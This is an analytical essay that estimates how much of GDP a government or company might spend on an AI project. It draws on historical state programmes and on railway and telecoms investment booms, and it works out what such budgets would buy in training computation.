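In 2020, Levin and Maas proposed that AI research might at some point reach a "runway", when the main theoretical breakthroughs are complete and researchers can divide the remaining work into well-defined engineering problems. A very large budget could then cut the time to completion from a decade or more to a few years. Before that point, the same budget would achieve little. They suggest that even if the United States had spent 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935.

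Levin and Maas explain the difference by a problem's "surface area", meaning how many people can usefully work on it at once. Extra researchers mostly wait when each discovery depends on the one before, but separate teams can work in parallel once the parts are known. They also allow that AI may never have a runway, a period in which a huge budget would be useful, because a single cheap discovery might suddenly make existing computers enough for high-level machine intelligence.

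They list several signs that would help an observer judge whether AI has reached a runway. By 2026 some of these are easier to see than they were in 2020:

- Progress should depend heavily on things money can buy. This clearly holds at OpenAI and Anthropic, which spend more on computing than on anything else.
- Researchers should know how results improve with extra resources. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error falls as they add computation, but not how much computation would produce HLMI.
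- The remaining work should divide into known parts that can proceed in parallel. Several laboratories are pursuing similar methods, but there is no agreed list of steps that would add up to HLMI.
- Tests should give quick feedback. Software can often check an answer in mathematics or programming at once, while the results of managing a company may take years to appear.
- Well-informed organisations should suddenly seek, and get, far more money. AI laboratories have done both since Levin and Maas wrote.

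The last sign has changed the most, and by Levin and Maas's reasoning it is evidence that laboratories have found productive uses for much larger budgets. This evidence is weaker than it would be for a project without customers, because AI laboratories can earn money from systems that fall far short of HLMI. Investors may therefore support very large budgets without believing that HLMI is close. Levin and Maas also warn that companies and governments can misjudge where the runway begins.

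The other conditions hold only in part. American officials describe China as a rival, though it is disputed whether China is racing. HLMI has no equivalent of the first atomic explosion or the Moon landing. Machines might meet its definition gradually, and people could disagree for years about whether they had. There is also no single public payer, since private investors and customers provide most of the money in the United States.

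Not all of these differences imply lower spending. Revenue from customers could make an AI project easier to sustain than Apollo, which had nothing to sell. Without a clear endpoint, funding might continue after a government would otherwise have declared success, or voters might give up sooner. The Manhattan Project and Apollo can't show which is more likely, because both had clear endpoints.

### Projects that the comparison leaves out

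Forecasters tend to choose the Manhattan Project and Apollo as precedents because both were enormous and successful. The Soviet Union also tried to land people on the Moon, but its N1 rocket failed on all four test flights, and the attempt rarely appears in lists of great state projects. The table adds five other state programmes. Where no reliable peak-year figure exists, the share is an average over the programme's life.

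| Programme | Cost | Share of the country's GDP in a year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $25.8 billion | 0.46% at peak | Six landings |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | 0.4% at peak | Working bombs |
| US energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion in 2008 dollars | 0.1% at peak | Mixed, with no single result |
| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1984–93 | About $30 billion | 0.07% at peak | No missile shield |
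| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | About $3 billion | 0.003% on average | Completed early |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–93 | About $1 billion | 0.002% on average | Missed its main AI goals |
| Fifth Generation project, 1982–92 | About ¥54 billion | 0.0015% on average | Prototypes with few users |

Two of these were AI projects, and they were part of a race. Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that could reason logically and converse in ordinary language. This worried American officials, and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started the Strategic Computing Initiative partly in response. DARPA wanted machines that could see, understand speech and plan. It spent about $100 million a year on what Levin and Maas regard as an early attempt at artificial general intelligence. They conclude that DARPA wrongly believed the path to that goal was already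 clear enough for a large project to speed up progress greatly.

The Japanese researchers built working parallel computers, but ordinary processors improved so quickly that few customers wanted the specialised machines. DARPA's programme advanced parallel computing and produced some useful military software, but did not achieve general machine intelligence. As a share of GDP, each programme cost less than one hundredth of what the Manhattan Project did at its peak. A perceived rival was evidently not enough to raise an AI budget close to 1% of GDP. This may be weak evidence about a future race, because in the 1980s few politicians believed that AI could soon decide the balance of power, and researchers had far fewer ways to turn money into better systems.

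The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles, is a closer match for the political conditions. The country faced a powerful rival, the president was committed, and the government was the only funder, but no one knew how to build the shield. A panel of the American Physical Society concluded in 1987 that the laser and particle-beam weapons would need at least another decade of research before anyone could judge whether they would work. Spending peaked at about $4 billion a year. In 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the government renamed the programme and shifted its focus to shorter-range missiles.

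Energy research lacked a clear goal. President Carter called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war", but the Congressional Research Service (CRS) notes that the programme was supposed to provide several sources of energy, protect the environment and produce technologies that companies could sell. These aims sometimes conflicted. The programme cost more than Apollo over 35 years, according to CRS figures, but it never took more than 0.1% of GDP, and its funding dropped steadily in the 1980s as oil prices fell.

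The Human Genome Project succeeded at a tiny fraction of Apollo's cost, so projects with a clear goal and a known method don't always require a large share of GDP. Halfway through the project, a race raised spending, though from a very low level. In 1998 the scientist Craig Venter announced a private company, later called Celera, that would sequence the genome first. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that was funding part of the public project, roughly doubled its support within days, and the public laboratories brought their deadlines forward.

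The largest projects are the right ones to examine when estimating the most a government might spend on AI, and failed projects matter to that estimate only if they cost more. But using only the Manhattan Project and Apollo to predict what a government would spend if it began an AI project biases the prediction upwards. The median for the seven programmes in the table is 0.07% of GDP, though they aren't a random sample either.

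The Manhattan Project and Apollo don't mark an upper limit on spending, even for state projects. Wellerstein estimates that the United States spent about $2.5 billion on building B-29 bombers in the Second World War, more than it spent on the atomic bomb. However, that money went toward mass-producing a working design, not inventing something new. The F-35 fighter may be a better guide to sustained spending. Levin and Maas cite a projection that it will cost about $16 billion a year over 60 years, an annual cost equal to roughly 0.08% of US GDP when they wrote.

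### When companies already spend more

The AI industry's spending as a share of GDP passed the peaks of the Manhattan Project and Apollo some time ago. In 2026 the four largest buyers of data centres plan capital expenditure of about 2.3% of US GDP, around five times Apollo's highest share. Companies have exceeded these peaks without a government project, so it might seem pointless to ask whether a race could raise spending that high.

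But the Manhattan Project and Apollo were single projects, while the 2.3% covers four companies and their cloud customers. The peak share of 0.4% of GDP would be about $128 billion in 2026, and no AI project has a budget that large yet.

An AI project may soon match the Manhattan Project and Apollo as a share of GDP. If OpenAI keeps to its $856 billion plan, its yearly computing bill will pass 0.4% of GDP between 2027 and 2029, depending on how quickly spending grows. Research computing alone would average 0.30% to 0.35%, a little below the two programmes' peaks but above their lifetime averages of about 0.2%.

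This would also overturn an assumption made in 2020 by Levin and Maas, who defined a Manhattan-scale effort as one with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing AI projects and expected that only a few wealthy governments could afford it. Ten times OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 would be $500 billion, or 1.6% of US GDP, several times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. If the US government spent only the historical 0.4% of GDP, it would have about two and a half times OpenAI's computing budget, and less than Amazon invests in a year. To pull far ahead of the companies, it would have to spend a much larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project or Apollo did, or take control of chips that the companies already own.

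## Railways, telecoms and other investment booms as a comparison

The AI industry's investment has passed the Manhattan Project's and Apollo's peak shares of GDP, so in 2025 and 2026 writers looking for a precedent turned from single projects to whole industries, and many chose the railways. Wooldridge (2025), in *AI's Future May Be Written in Railroads' Past*, found "extraordinary parallels" between the two booms. Tunguz, in *Are We Being Railroaded by AI?*, put AI infrastructure spending at 1.6% of US GDP in 2024 and the railways' peak at 6%, and projected that AI spending would reach $983 billion by 2030. UBS already estimates $1 trillion for 2026, although its figure may cover different spending.

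Industry-wide booms are better evidence on whether spending settles at a share of GDP than on what one project would spend, which they can't show directly. They help with the first question because they happened repeatedly and there are records of what came afterwards.

### British railways

The British Railway Mania of the 1840s was the largest of these booms relative to the economy, and usable figures exist for every year. The table shows each year's railway investment as a share of GDP, calculated from the figures for both in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko 2010).

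| Year | Railway investment | Share of UK GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1838 | £10.7 million | 2.1% |
| 1844 | £5.0 million | 1.0% |
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% |
| 1846 | £30.0 million | 5.2% |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5.7% |
| 1849 | £24.8 million | 4.2% |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% |
| 1851 | £9.9 million | 1.8% |
| 1856 | £9.0 million | 1.2% |
| 1860 | £10.9 million | 1.4% |

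In 1847 railways took half of all investment in the country and more than twice what the government spent on its armed forces. Private individuals supplied almost all the money. The share rose by 6.3 percentage points in three years, or about 2.1 points a year. That is more than twice the pace Slok gives for AI investment.

Railway spending peaked after enthusiasm had faded. Each new line needed an Act of Parliament, and Parliament approved a record 4,538 miles in 1846, 1,354 miles in 1847 and only 8 miles in 1850. Companies kept building because even a small return was better than abandoning a line and earning nothing. Much of the spending in 1848 and 1849 therefore went to lines that investors had come to regret backing.

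### American railways

In *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, Ahamed (2026) puts the early-1870s peak in American railway investment at nearly 5% of GDP. Justin Fox puts it at nearly 6% in a Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives (2025) republished. For the 1870s and 1880s together, Ahamed gives an average of 2.5% and Fox gives 2.4%.

Fox took his spending figures from Ulmer's *Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities* (1960), which gives a peak of $429 million in 1871. Ahamed's peak of $400 million is only 7% lower, so most of the gap between their shares must come from the estimates of GDP. Fox's share implies a GDP of roughly $7.5 billion, and Ahamed's implies a little over $8 billion. The US government didn't compile national accounts at the time, so later scholars have had to reconstruct GDP from censuses and other partial records.

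The spending figure for 1871 is rough because Ulmer had no direct data on capital expenditure for that year. He took a sample of companies from 1873, which owned about 23% of the industry's track and equipment by value, and worked out how their spending related to track mileage and construction costs. He then applied the same ratio to 1870, 1871 and 1872. When he tried a similar method on 1912–1928, for which he had real figures, the estimates were off by 12% on average and by 46% in the worst year. He advised readers to rely on averages over several years instead of single-year figures.

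Americans are often said to have spent about 3% of GDP on railways in the 1850s. The figure comes from *Railroad Infrastructure Investments and Economic Development in the Antebellum United States* (Pereira, Hausman and Pereira), which estimates how much railway investment added to output. The 3% may therefore measure the railways' contribution to GDP instead of what companies spent. Ulmer's data allow a rough check. The whole network had a book value of $1.2 billion in 1860. Even if companies had built all of it in the preceding ten years, they would have spent an average of about 3.3% of GDP a year. Part of the network was older, so the true average was probably between 2% and 3%.

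### The 20% figure

Wccftech's *AI CapEx Might Equal ~2 Percent Of US GDP In 2025* (August 2025) puts peak railway spending much higher, at about 20% of US GDP, and concludes that the AI boom has plenty of room to grow. The article gives no source for the 20% figure, which comes directly after its summary of a post by the investor Paul Kedrosky.

In the passage of his post that Willison (2025) quotes, Kedrosky estimated AI capex at "around 20% of the peak spending on railroads, as a percentage of GDP". The 20% is the ratio of his figure for AI, 1.2% of GDP, to his figure for railways, 6%. Wccftech most likely mistook this ratio for a share of GDP.

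A Hacker News commenter called tripletao could not find a source for the figure and suggested that somebody had divided several years of British spending by one year's GDP. Odlyzko gives totals of this kind, putting investment in each of the British booms of the 1840s and 1860s at 15% to 20% of GDP over several years. From Poverty to Progress' *Railroads, Engines, Chips, and AI* gives "perhaps 10–20 percent of GDP" for railways in some peak years, also well above any yearly figure in Odlyzko's data.

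A peak of 20% of GDP for American railway investment is implausible. It would have meant spending about $1.5 billion in 1871, or more than 40% of the book value of all the railways the country had built by then. That value rose by about $200 million during the year, according to Ulmer's estimates.

### Telecoms and electric power

American investment in telecoms and fibre rose from about 0.8% of GDP before the boom to 1.2% in 2000, an increase of only 0.4 percentage points. The investment company Vanguard charts a larger rise of nearly 1.2 points over five to six years, so it must be using a wider definition of the industry or an earlier starting point.

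Some comparisons give telecoms a peak of 1% instead. According to Robeco's *Intelligent infrastructure*, that figure is for the building of 5G mobile networks, two decades after the dot-com boom. If the two series are comparable, telecoms spending nearly returned to its earlier peak.

Long-distance fibre was the best-known part of the boom but took a fairly small share of the money. Odlyzko puts the total cost of the new American networks at around $100 billion, or about 1% of one year's GDP. The boom is much larger if it is defined to include all information-processing equipment and software. Investment in that broader category peaked at 4.6% of GDP in late 2000, and Fox's figures in Advisor Perspectives show it back at 4.4% by mid-2025.

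Electrification was slower. According to Ulmer's figures, American power companies' capital spending was about $125 million in 1907, or 0.4% of GDP. It totaled $3.57 billion from 1923 to 1927, an average of just under 0.8% of GDP a year, and $2.82 billion from 1928 to 1932, about 0.65% a year, though it fell steeply once the Depression reached the industry. These amounts exclude the motors, wiring and appliances that factories and households bought to use the power, so the full cost of electrification was higher.

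### What happened after the peaks

| Boom | Peak share of GDP | Time from start to peak | Time within a fifth of the peak | Later low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1830s | 2.1% (1838) | 5 years | 3 years | 1.0% (1844) |
| British railways, 1840s | 7.3% (1847) | 3 years | 1 year | 1.2% (1856) |
| US railways, 1870s | 5–6% (1871) | About 6 years | About 3 years | About 1.3% (1875) |
| US telecoms | 1.2% (2000) | About 5 years | 2–3 years | Roughly 0.6% (2003) |
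| US electric power | 0.8% (1923–27 average) | About two decades | About 10 years | Fell sharply in the Depression |

None of the railway or telecoms booms held its peak for more than about three years. In Britain, the higher peak was also the shorter one. Railway spending stayed near 2% of GDP for three years in the 1830s, but near 7% for only one year in the 1840s.

British railway investment then settled, averaging 1.5% of GDP from 1851 to 1860 and staying between 1.2% and 1.9%. That is close to what MTAIR means by a fixed share, but the level was only a fifth of the peak and didn't last. In the 1860s another boom added about as much track as the one in the 1840s (Odlyzko, 2022, *The railway mania of the 1860s*).

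American railways had no such calm period until much later. *Trends and Cycles in Capital Formation by United States Railroads* (Ulmer, 1954) recommends using five-year averages. By that measure, yearly spending fell from $318 million around 1872 to $113 million around 1877. It recovered to $320 million around 1882, dropped to $216 million, rose to $307 million around 1891 and then fell to $84 million around 1897. As a share of GDP, spending fell as low as 0.3% in the depression after the crash of 1893. The share was generally lower and steadier in the twentieth century. It was about 0.8% in 1929, and by then most of the money went on replacing and improving old lines.

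These cases could lend some support to a forecast that AI spending will settle, but they suggest that it would settle well below its peak, at the cost of maintaining and slowly extending the network. For AI, that cost would be much higher relative to the peak, because chips wear out or go out of date much faster than track. Suppose an industry spends the same amount every year for five years and then stops expanding. Replacing what wears out would take a tenth of the former annual spending if the equipment lasts 50 years, the life Ulmer assumed for railway property, but all of it if the equipment lasts five years.

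AI companies that cut their spending by three-quarters, as American railways did after 1871, would therefore lose most of their computing capacity within a few years, whereas the railways kept their track. This gives AI companies a reason to keep spending if customers still want the capacity, but if customers don't, little of lasting use will remain.

### How much of each boom was a race

Rivalry, easy credit and mistaken forecasts can all lead an industry to build too much, but the kind of excess tends to differ with the cause. Two railway lines between the same towns suggest that companies were competing for the same traffic, while a line through empty country suggests that investors misjudged demand or that money was too easy to raise.

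The American railway boom produced what Ahamed calls a "ruinous duplication of lines", along with heavy construction in thinly populated states such as Michigan and Wisconsin. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the country's 350 railway companies were paying dividends.

Thompson notes that the US government backed the first transcontinental line with loans and land grants as a wartime measure to keep California in the Union. After that line opened in 1869, several companies raced to build a second. The banker Jay Cooke promised to raise $100 million for one of them, the Northern Pacific, whose line was to run from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast.

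Credit limited how far that race could go. Railway companies financed more than three-quarters of the boom with bonds, many of which they sold in Europe. European investors lost interest after the Franco-Prussian War, and by early 1873 Cooke had raised only $14 million. He lent the railway his depositors' money, and in September his bank failed. National railway spending fell from $387 million in 1872 to $151 million in 1874. The companies still had reason to compete, but they could no longer borrow. Rivalry may have influenced where they built more than how much they could spend.

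Odlyzko puts most of the blame for Britain's railway boom of the 1840s on forecasts of demand. Sceptics had warned investors about the smaller boom of the 1830s, and share prices did collapse, but many of the lines built then later made good profits. Investors concluded that the sceptics would be wrong again. Between 1845 and 1850 the network grew to 2.7 times its size while its revenue only doubled, so revenue per mile fell by 23%.

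Rivalry between railways made some of those forecasts wrong. Promoters hired "traffic takers" to count the people and goods already travelling along a proposed route, but their method didn't allow for competition from other new lines. A forecast could be reasonable for one railway but far too high once three companies had built lines because of it. Credit played a larger part in the 1860s boom, which Odlyzko attributes to financial innovations, opaque accounts and looser regulation.

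In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid fibre along the same routes, relying on a badly wrong forecast of internet traffic. Executives claimed that traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing nearly thirteenfold a year, when it was doubling about once a year. By common estimates, companies were using only 3% to 5% of the fibre in 2002. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest builders, filed for bankruptcy that year.

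Electric power is a rough example of an investment boom without much of a race, because by the 1920s most American power companies had local monopolies under state regulation. They still invested about two-thirds as large a share of GDP as telecoms companies did at their peak, so strong demand can evidently support heavy spending without rivals. The power companies' investment also took much longer to peak and stayed near its peak for longer, so rivalry may make a boom steeper and shorter without making it much larger. These few cases can't show this conclusively, because the industries differed in many other ways.

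Ahamed thinks competition is driving the AI boom. He says technology companies may know they are collectively overinvesting, but each believes the rewards for winning are so large that it has to keep investing. The contest models use the same reasoning. The railway record is consistent with it but does not show how much of the spending it explains.

No railway or telecoms company was competing for a prize like HLMI. A railway company that reached a town first could hope to keep most of its traffic, but it gained little advantage in the next town and none outside the transport business. If AI companies believe that the first to build HLMI will gain a lasting lead, they could rationally spend more than railway companies did. Spending in these booms therefore can't serve as an upper limit on the cost of a race for HLMI.

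### From an industry's share to a project's

The railway and telecoms percentages cover hundreds of companies, while MTAIR's and Cotra's figures are for one project. The conversion is

project's share of GDP = industry's share of GDP × project's part of the industry's spending

The London and Birmingham Railway, one of Britain's main lines, was completed in 1838 after five years of construction and cost about £5 million. British railway investment over those five years totalled £22.7 million, an average of 0.94% of GDP a year. The line accounted for 22% of that investment, or about 0.2% of GDP a year.

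The Northern Pacific would have needed a similar share of GDP but a much smaller share of its industry's spending. If Cooke had raised the full $100 million and the company had spent it over five years, it would have spent $20 million a year, about 0.25% of US GDP but only 5% of what all American railways were spending at the peak.

Amazon, the largest investor in AI infrastructure, accounts for up to 22% of UBS's $1 trillion total for 2026, which happens to match the London and Birmingham Railway's share. But Amazon builds mainly for its cloud customers, so OpenAI's research computing budget of about $36 billion is a better measure of one AI project. It equals 3.6% of UBS's total, though the comparison is approximate because OpenAI mostly rents its chips and UBS counts purchases. The table applies both percentages to the historical peaks.

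| Industry's share of GDP | Largest company, at 22% of the total | Largest AI project, at 3.6% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (US telecoms, 2000) | 0.26% | 0.04% |
| 5% (US railways, 1871) | 1.1% | 0.18% |
| 7.3% (British railways, 1847) | 1.6% | 0.26% |

If AI investment matched the British railway peak as a share of GDP, it would be $2.3 trillion a year in the American economy of 2026. Even then, OpenAI's research computing would take only about 0.25% of GDP at its current share of AI investment. For it to reach 1% of GDP at that share, the industry would have to invest 28% of GDP.

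A project is more likely to reach 1% of GDP by taking a larger share of the industry's spending. If AI investment were 5% of GDP, one project would need a fifth of it, about the same as the London and Birmingham Railway's share of British railway investment. That could happen if most laboratories failed and their investors backed the survivor, or if a company like Amazon or Google switched its data centres to its own research.

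## What a given share of GDP would buy

A project that spent 1% of US GDP a year for three years could afford a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 400 times the largest run whose size is publicly known. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for HLMI, because estimates of the computation required differ by a factor of ten million.

### Epoch AI's national project

In July 2025 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that an American national project could complete by the end of 2027. The project would spend $244 billion a year for three years, or 0.8% of US GDP, which was NASA's share at the height of Apollo. The estimate multiplies these terms:

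- Hardware takes 80% of the budget, or about $195 billion a year.
- In the first year, each dollar of hardware buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, the figure for Nvidia's H100 chip in 16-bit arithmetic.
- Price-performance rises 1.3 times a year. The project keeps its older chips, so three years of purchases give it 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times the first year's capacity.
- The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.
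- The chips average 40% of their top speed.
- The chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than 16-bit but twice as fast.

The product is 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It would be half that in 16-bit arithmetic. A 100-day run uses 27% of a year's computing and leaves the rest for experiments. This fits Cotra's assumption that a project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run.

Epoch AI also made a second estimate by projecting Nvidia's sales to American buyers. It found that these would total the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It settled on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is between the two results and about 10,000 times the computation behind GPT-4. The gap between the two methods is smaller than it appears, since 27 million H100s running at 40% of their top 8-bit speed would manage only 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

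### The calculation at 2026 prices

Nvidia's GB300 has since replaced the H100 as the standard purchase. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) examined purchase orders from the summer of 2026 and found that a rack of 72 GB300s cost just under $5 million. Installing and connecting the rack brought the total to $5.7 million, or about $79,000 per chip. Each chip can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so a dollar buys roughly 1.4 times as much computing power as in Epoch AI's calculation.

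The assumption that 80% of the money goes on hardware now looks too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion, or 68%, is for computing hardware. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn estimates a similar share for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of hardware. Its figures, reported in Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, include 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, or 69% of the total.

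The table uses 70% for hardware and US GDP of $32 trillion, and otherwise keeps Epoch AI's terms. It compares each run with the training run for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and is the largest known to Epoch AI. Undisclosed runs may have been larger.

| Share of US GDP | Yearly budget | Capacity after three years, in H100 equivalents | Power at $47 billion per gigawatt | 100-day run | Multiple of Grok 4 |
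|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $16 billion | 1.4 million | 1 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 20 |
| 0.4% | $128 billion | 11 million | 8 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 160 |
| 1% | $320 billion | 29 million | 20 GW | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 390 |
| 3% | $960 billion | 86 million | 61 GW | 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1,200 |

The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, could already handle the smallest of these runs. It has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At 1% of GDP, the project would own more computing power than all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, which totalled about 20 million H100 equivalents.

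The same share of GDP buys more computing power for some buyers than for others. Data Gravity's prices are for small orders, and large customers pay less. Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. In Epoch AI's price data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. A Google project that spent 0.4% of GDP might therefore match one that spent 1% and bought from Nvidia.

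The table treats the share as a whole project's budget, whereas Cotra's 1% would all go on a single run and so allows much more computation. Data Gravity's figures imply that a GB300 costs its owner about $2.30 an hour over a five-year life, including electricity and space. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* gives $2.31 for the largest data-centre operators. At that price, that 1%, or $320 billion, would pay for a run of about 10³⁰ FLOP, five times the figure in the table. But completing it in 100 days would take 58 million GB300s, with about seven times the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

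### When the share stops rising

The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Most of this growth came from higher spending, since the cost of a training run grew 3.5-fold a year.

If spending stays at a fixed share of GDP, as in Cotra's model, computing power grows only through GDP growth and better price-performance. With GDP growing 4% a year before adjusting for inflation, and price-performance improving by Epoch AI's factor of 1.3 a year, computing power grows by a factor of 1.35 a year. A tenfold increase then takes nearly eight years, compared with about a year and a half when computing power grows by a factor of four to five a year.

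Price-performance may be improving faster than that. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year between 2023 and 2025, after inflation. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about five and a half years. However, the measure counts fast 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly to serve finished models. A GB300 delivers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 by this measure, but only about 1.5 times as much in 8-bit arithmetic.

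Growth in computing capacity would slow gradually for a project that owns its chips. Suppose its spending has been rising 3.5 times a year and then grows only as fast as GDP. Most of the project's chips are new, so another year of purchases at the same level doubles its capacity, and the following year raises it 1.7 times. If the chips last five years, the first tenfold increase in capacity takes just under five years and later ones take nearly eight. Growth would slow immediately for a laboratory that rents, because its bill already covers all the computing it uses.

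A project could also make its training runs longer. Epoch AI found that the duration of leading runs had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, but that runs longer than about nine months probably don't make economic sense. Going from 100 days to nine months would give a one-time 2.7-fold increase in computation. If the trend continued, developers would reach the nine-month limit in about 2027.

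### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in computing power would affect what AI systems can do. They measured ability by "time horizon", a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a person would need for the software tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

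In the model, the time horizon depends on the computation used in training and on the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing, and new improvements may get harder to find. Since time horizons and computing both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing would also halve that of the time horizon.

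Two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, provided a check on part of the model. Models within a family differ in size but use nearly the same methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of computation. A single slope fitted both families well over a roughly 10,000-fold range, though the gains seemed to level off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all the Llama models on the same body of text. Adjusting for this improved the fit.

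In OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in 2025, growth in computing slows from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown delays the date when systems complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. It delays an 80% success rate by seven years, because more of the progress needed to reach that higher standard comes after the slowdown begins.

A fixed share of GDP would have a larger effect. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's computing and the time horizon grew at almost the same rate. If computing then grew by a factor of only 1.35 a year, their model implies that the time horizon would double every 2.3 years instead of every seven months.

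The weak point is inferring cause from correlation. Many things grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, and the comparison of model families shows how training computation affects results, but not how experiments affect algorithms. Later evidence also fits poorly with strict proportionality. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while OpenAI's computing kept growing about fourfold a year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, probably account for much of the difference. Progress can evidently speed up without faster growth in computing, so it might also slow by less than the model predicts.

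### How much computation HLMI might need

Cotra's 2020 estimates used the human brain as a reference point. In the group of estimates she gave the most weight, a transformative model performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her central estimate for the brain. It has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models need more training examples.

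Her biggest source of uncertainty was how much experience a model needs for each training example. An example takes only a moment when a model is learning to predict the next word, but might take years when it is learning to run a business, because the results of a decision can take that long to become clear. Her median requirement ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how long each example takes. A year is about 30 million times as long as a second, which is enough to explain this ten-million-fold gap.

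Those estimates assume the methods of 2020. Since then, the computation used in leading training runs has grown about 10,000-fold, and the methods have become more efficient. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* that efficiency improves about 3-fold a year, so developers need a third as much computation for the same result as the year before, though the evidence can't rule out rates from 2-fold to 6-fold.

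| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Cotra's lowest median, in 2028 | Cotra's highest median, in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 4 × 10³⁵ FLOP |
| 3 times | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.5 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| 6 times | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 × 10³¹ FLOP |

At the middle rate of improvement, a project spending 0.05% of US GDP could afford the lowest requirement six times over, while one spending 3% would fall short of the highest by a factor of about 25,000. The lowest requirement combined with the fastest improvement already looks wrong. It implies that about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough to build HLMI in 2026, but Grok 4 used more computation than that and no developer has built HLMI.

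The fourth premise, that the share decides feasibility, is therefore true only for a narrow range of requirements. Spending 3% of GDP instead of 0.05% buys 60 times as much computation, but Cotra's medians differ by a factor of up to ten million. If every factor of ten in that range were equally likely, the difference between 0.05% and 3% would have about a one-in-four chance of deciding whether HLMI was affordable in 2028. The difference between 0.4% and 1% would have about a one-in-eighteen chance.

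A project may also be limited more by something other than computation, such as data. Bengio and colleagues conclude that computing, data and algorithms could all keep growing exponentially until about 2030, but that experts disagree about what happens afterwards. They estimate that the public internet contains about 10¹³ tokens (words or parts of words) of high-quality text, and that developers already train models on nearly that much.

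Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* is more optimistic about data. It counts about 500 trillion words of text on the indexed web, much of it presumably of lower quality, and expects images, audio and video to roughly triple the supply. Models can also generate their own training data in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. That will help less with jobs such as management, which HLMI must also be able to do.

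More money can't always shorten research either. Developers run smaller experiments before a large training run because a mistake at full scale is expensive. Epoch AI suggests that these experiments are partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. The model was also a commercial disappointment. Bengio and colleagues note that it improved about as much as its size predicted, but that OpenAI discontinued it anyway.

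### From money to working chips

Prices rise when buyers want more computing than suppliers can deliver. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly cost of renting a graphics processor rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. If a project's hardware prices rose by the same amount, 1% of GDP would buy only as much hardware as 0.77% did before.

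The demand came from customers as well as research. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run out faster at busy times. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged.

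A state project spending $320 billion a year would add about a third to the $1 trillion that UBS expects companies to spend on AI in 2026, and it would compete with them for many of the same parts. Each GB300 comes with 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so a memory shortage can delay servers even when there are enough processors. A government could put its own orders first, but then some of its computing would be taken from companies rather than added to the total. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might lead a government to start such a project and also cut off its supply of chips.

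Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the time between a decision to invest and a working system. A laboratory can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but a very large data centre takes two to three years to build and a new advanced chip factory four to five. These delays would move the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. OpenAI expected to triple its spending on computing in 2026, so its planned spending did not yet show any such slowdown.

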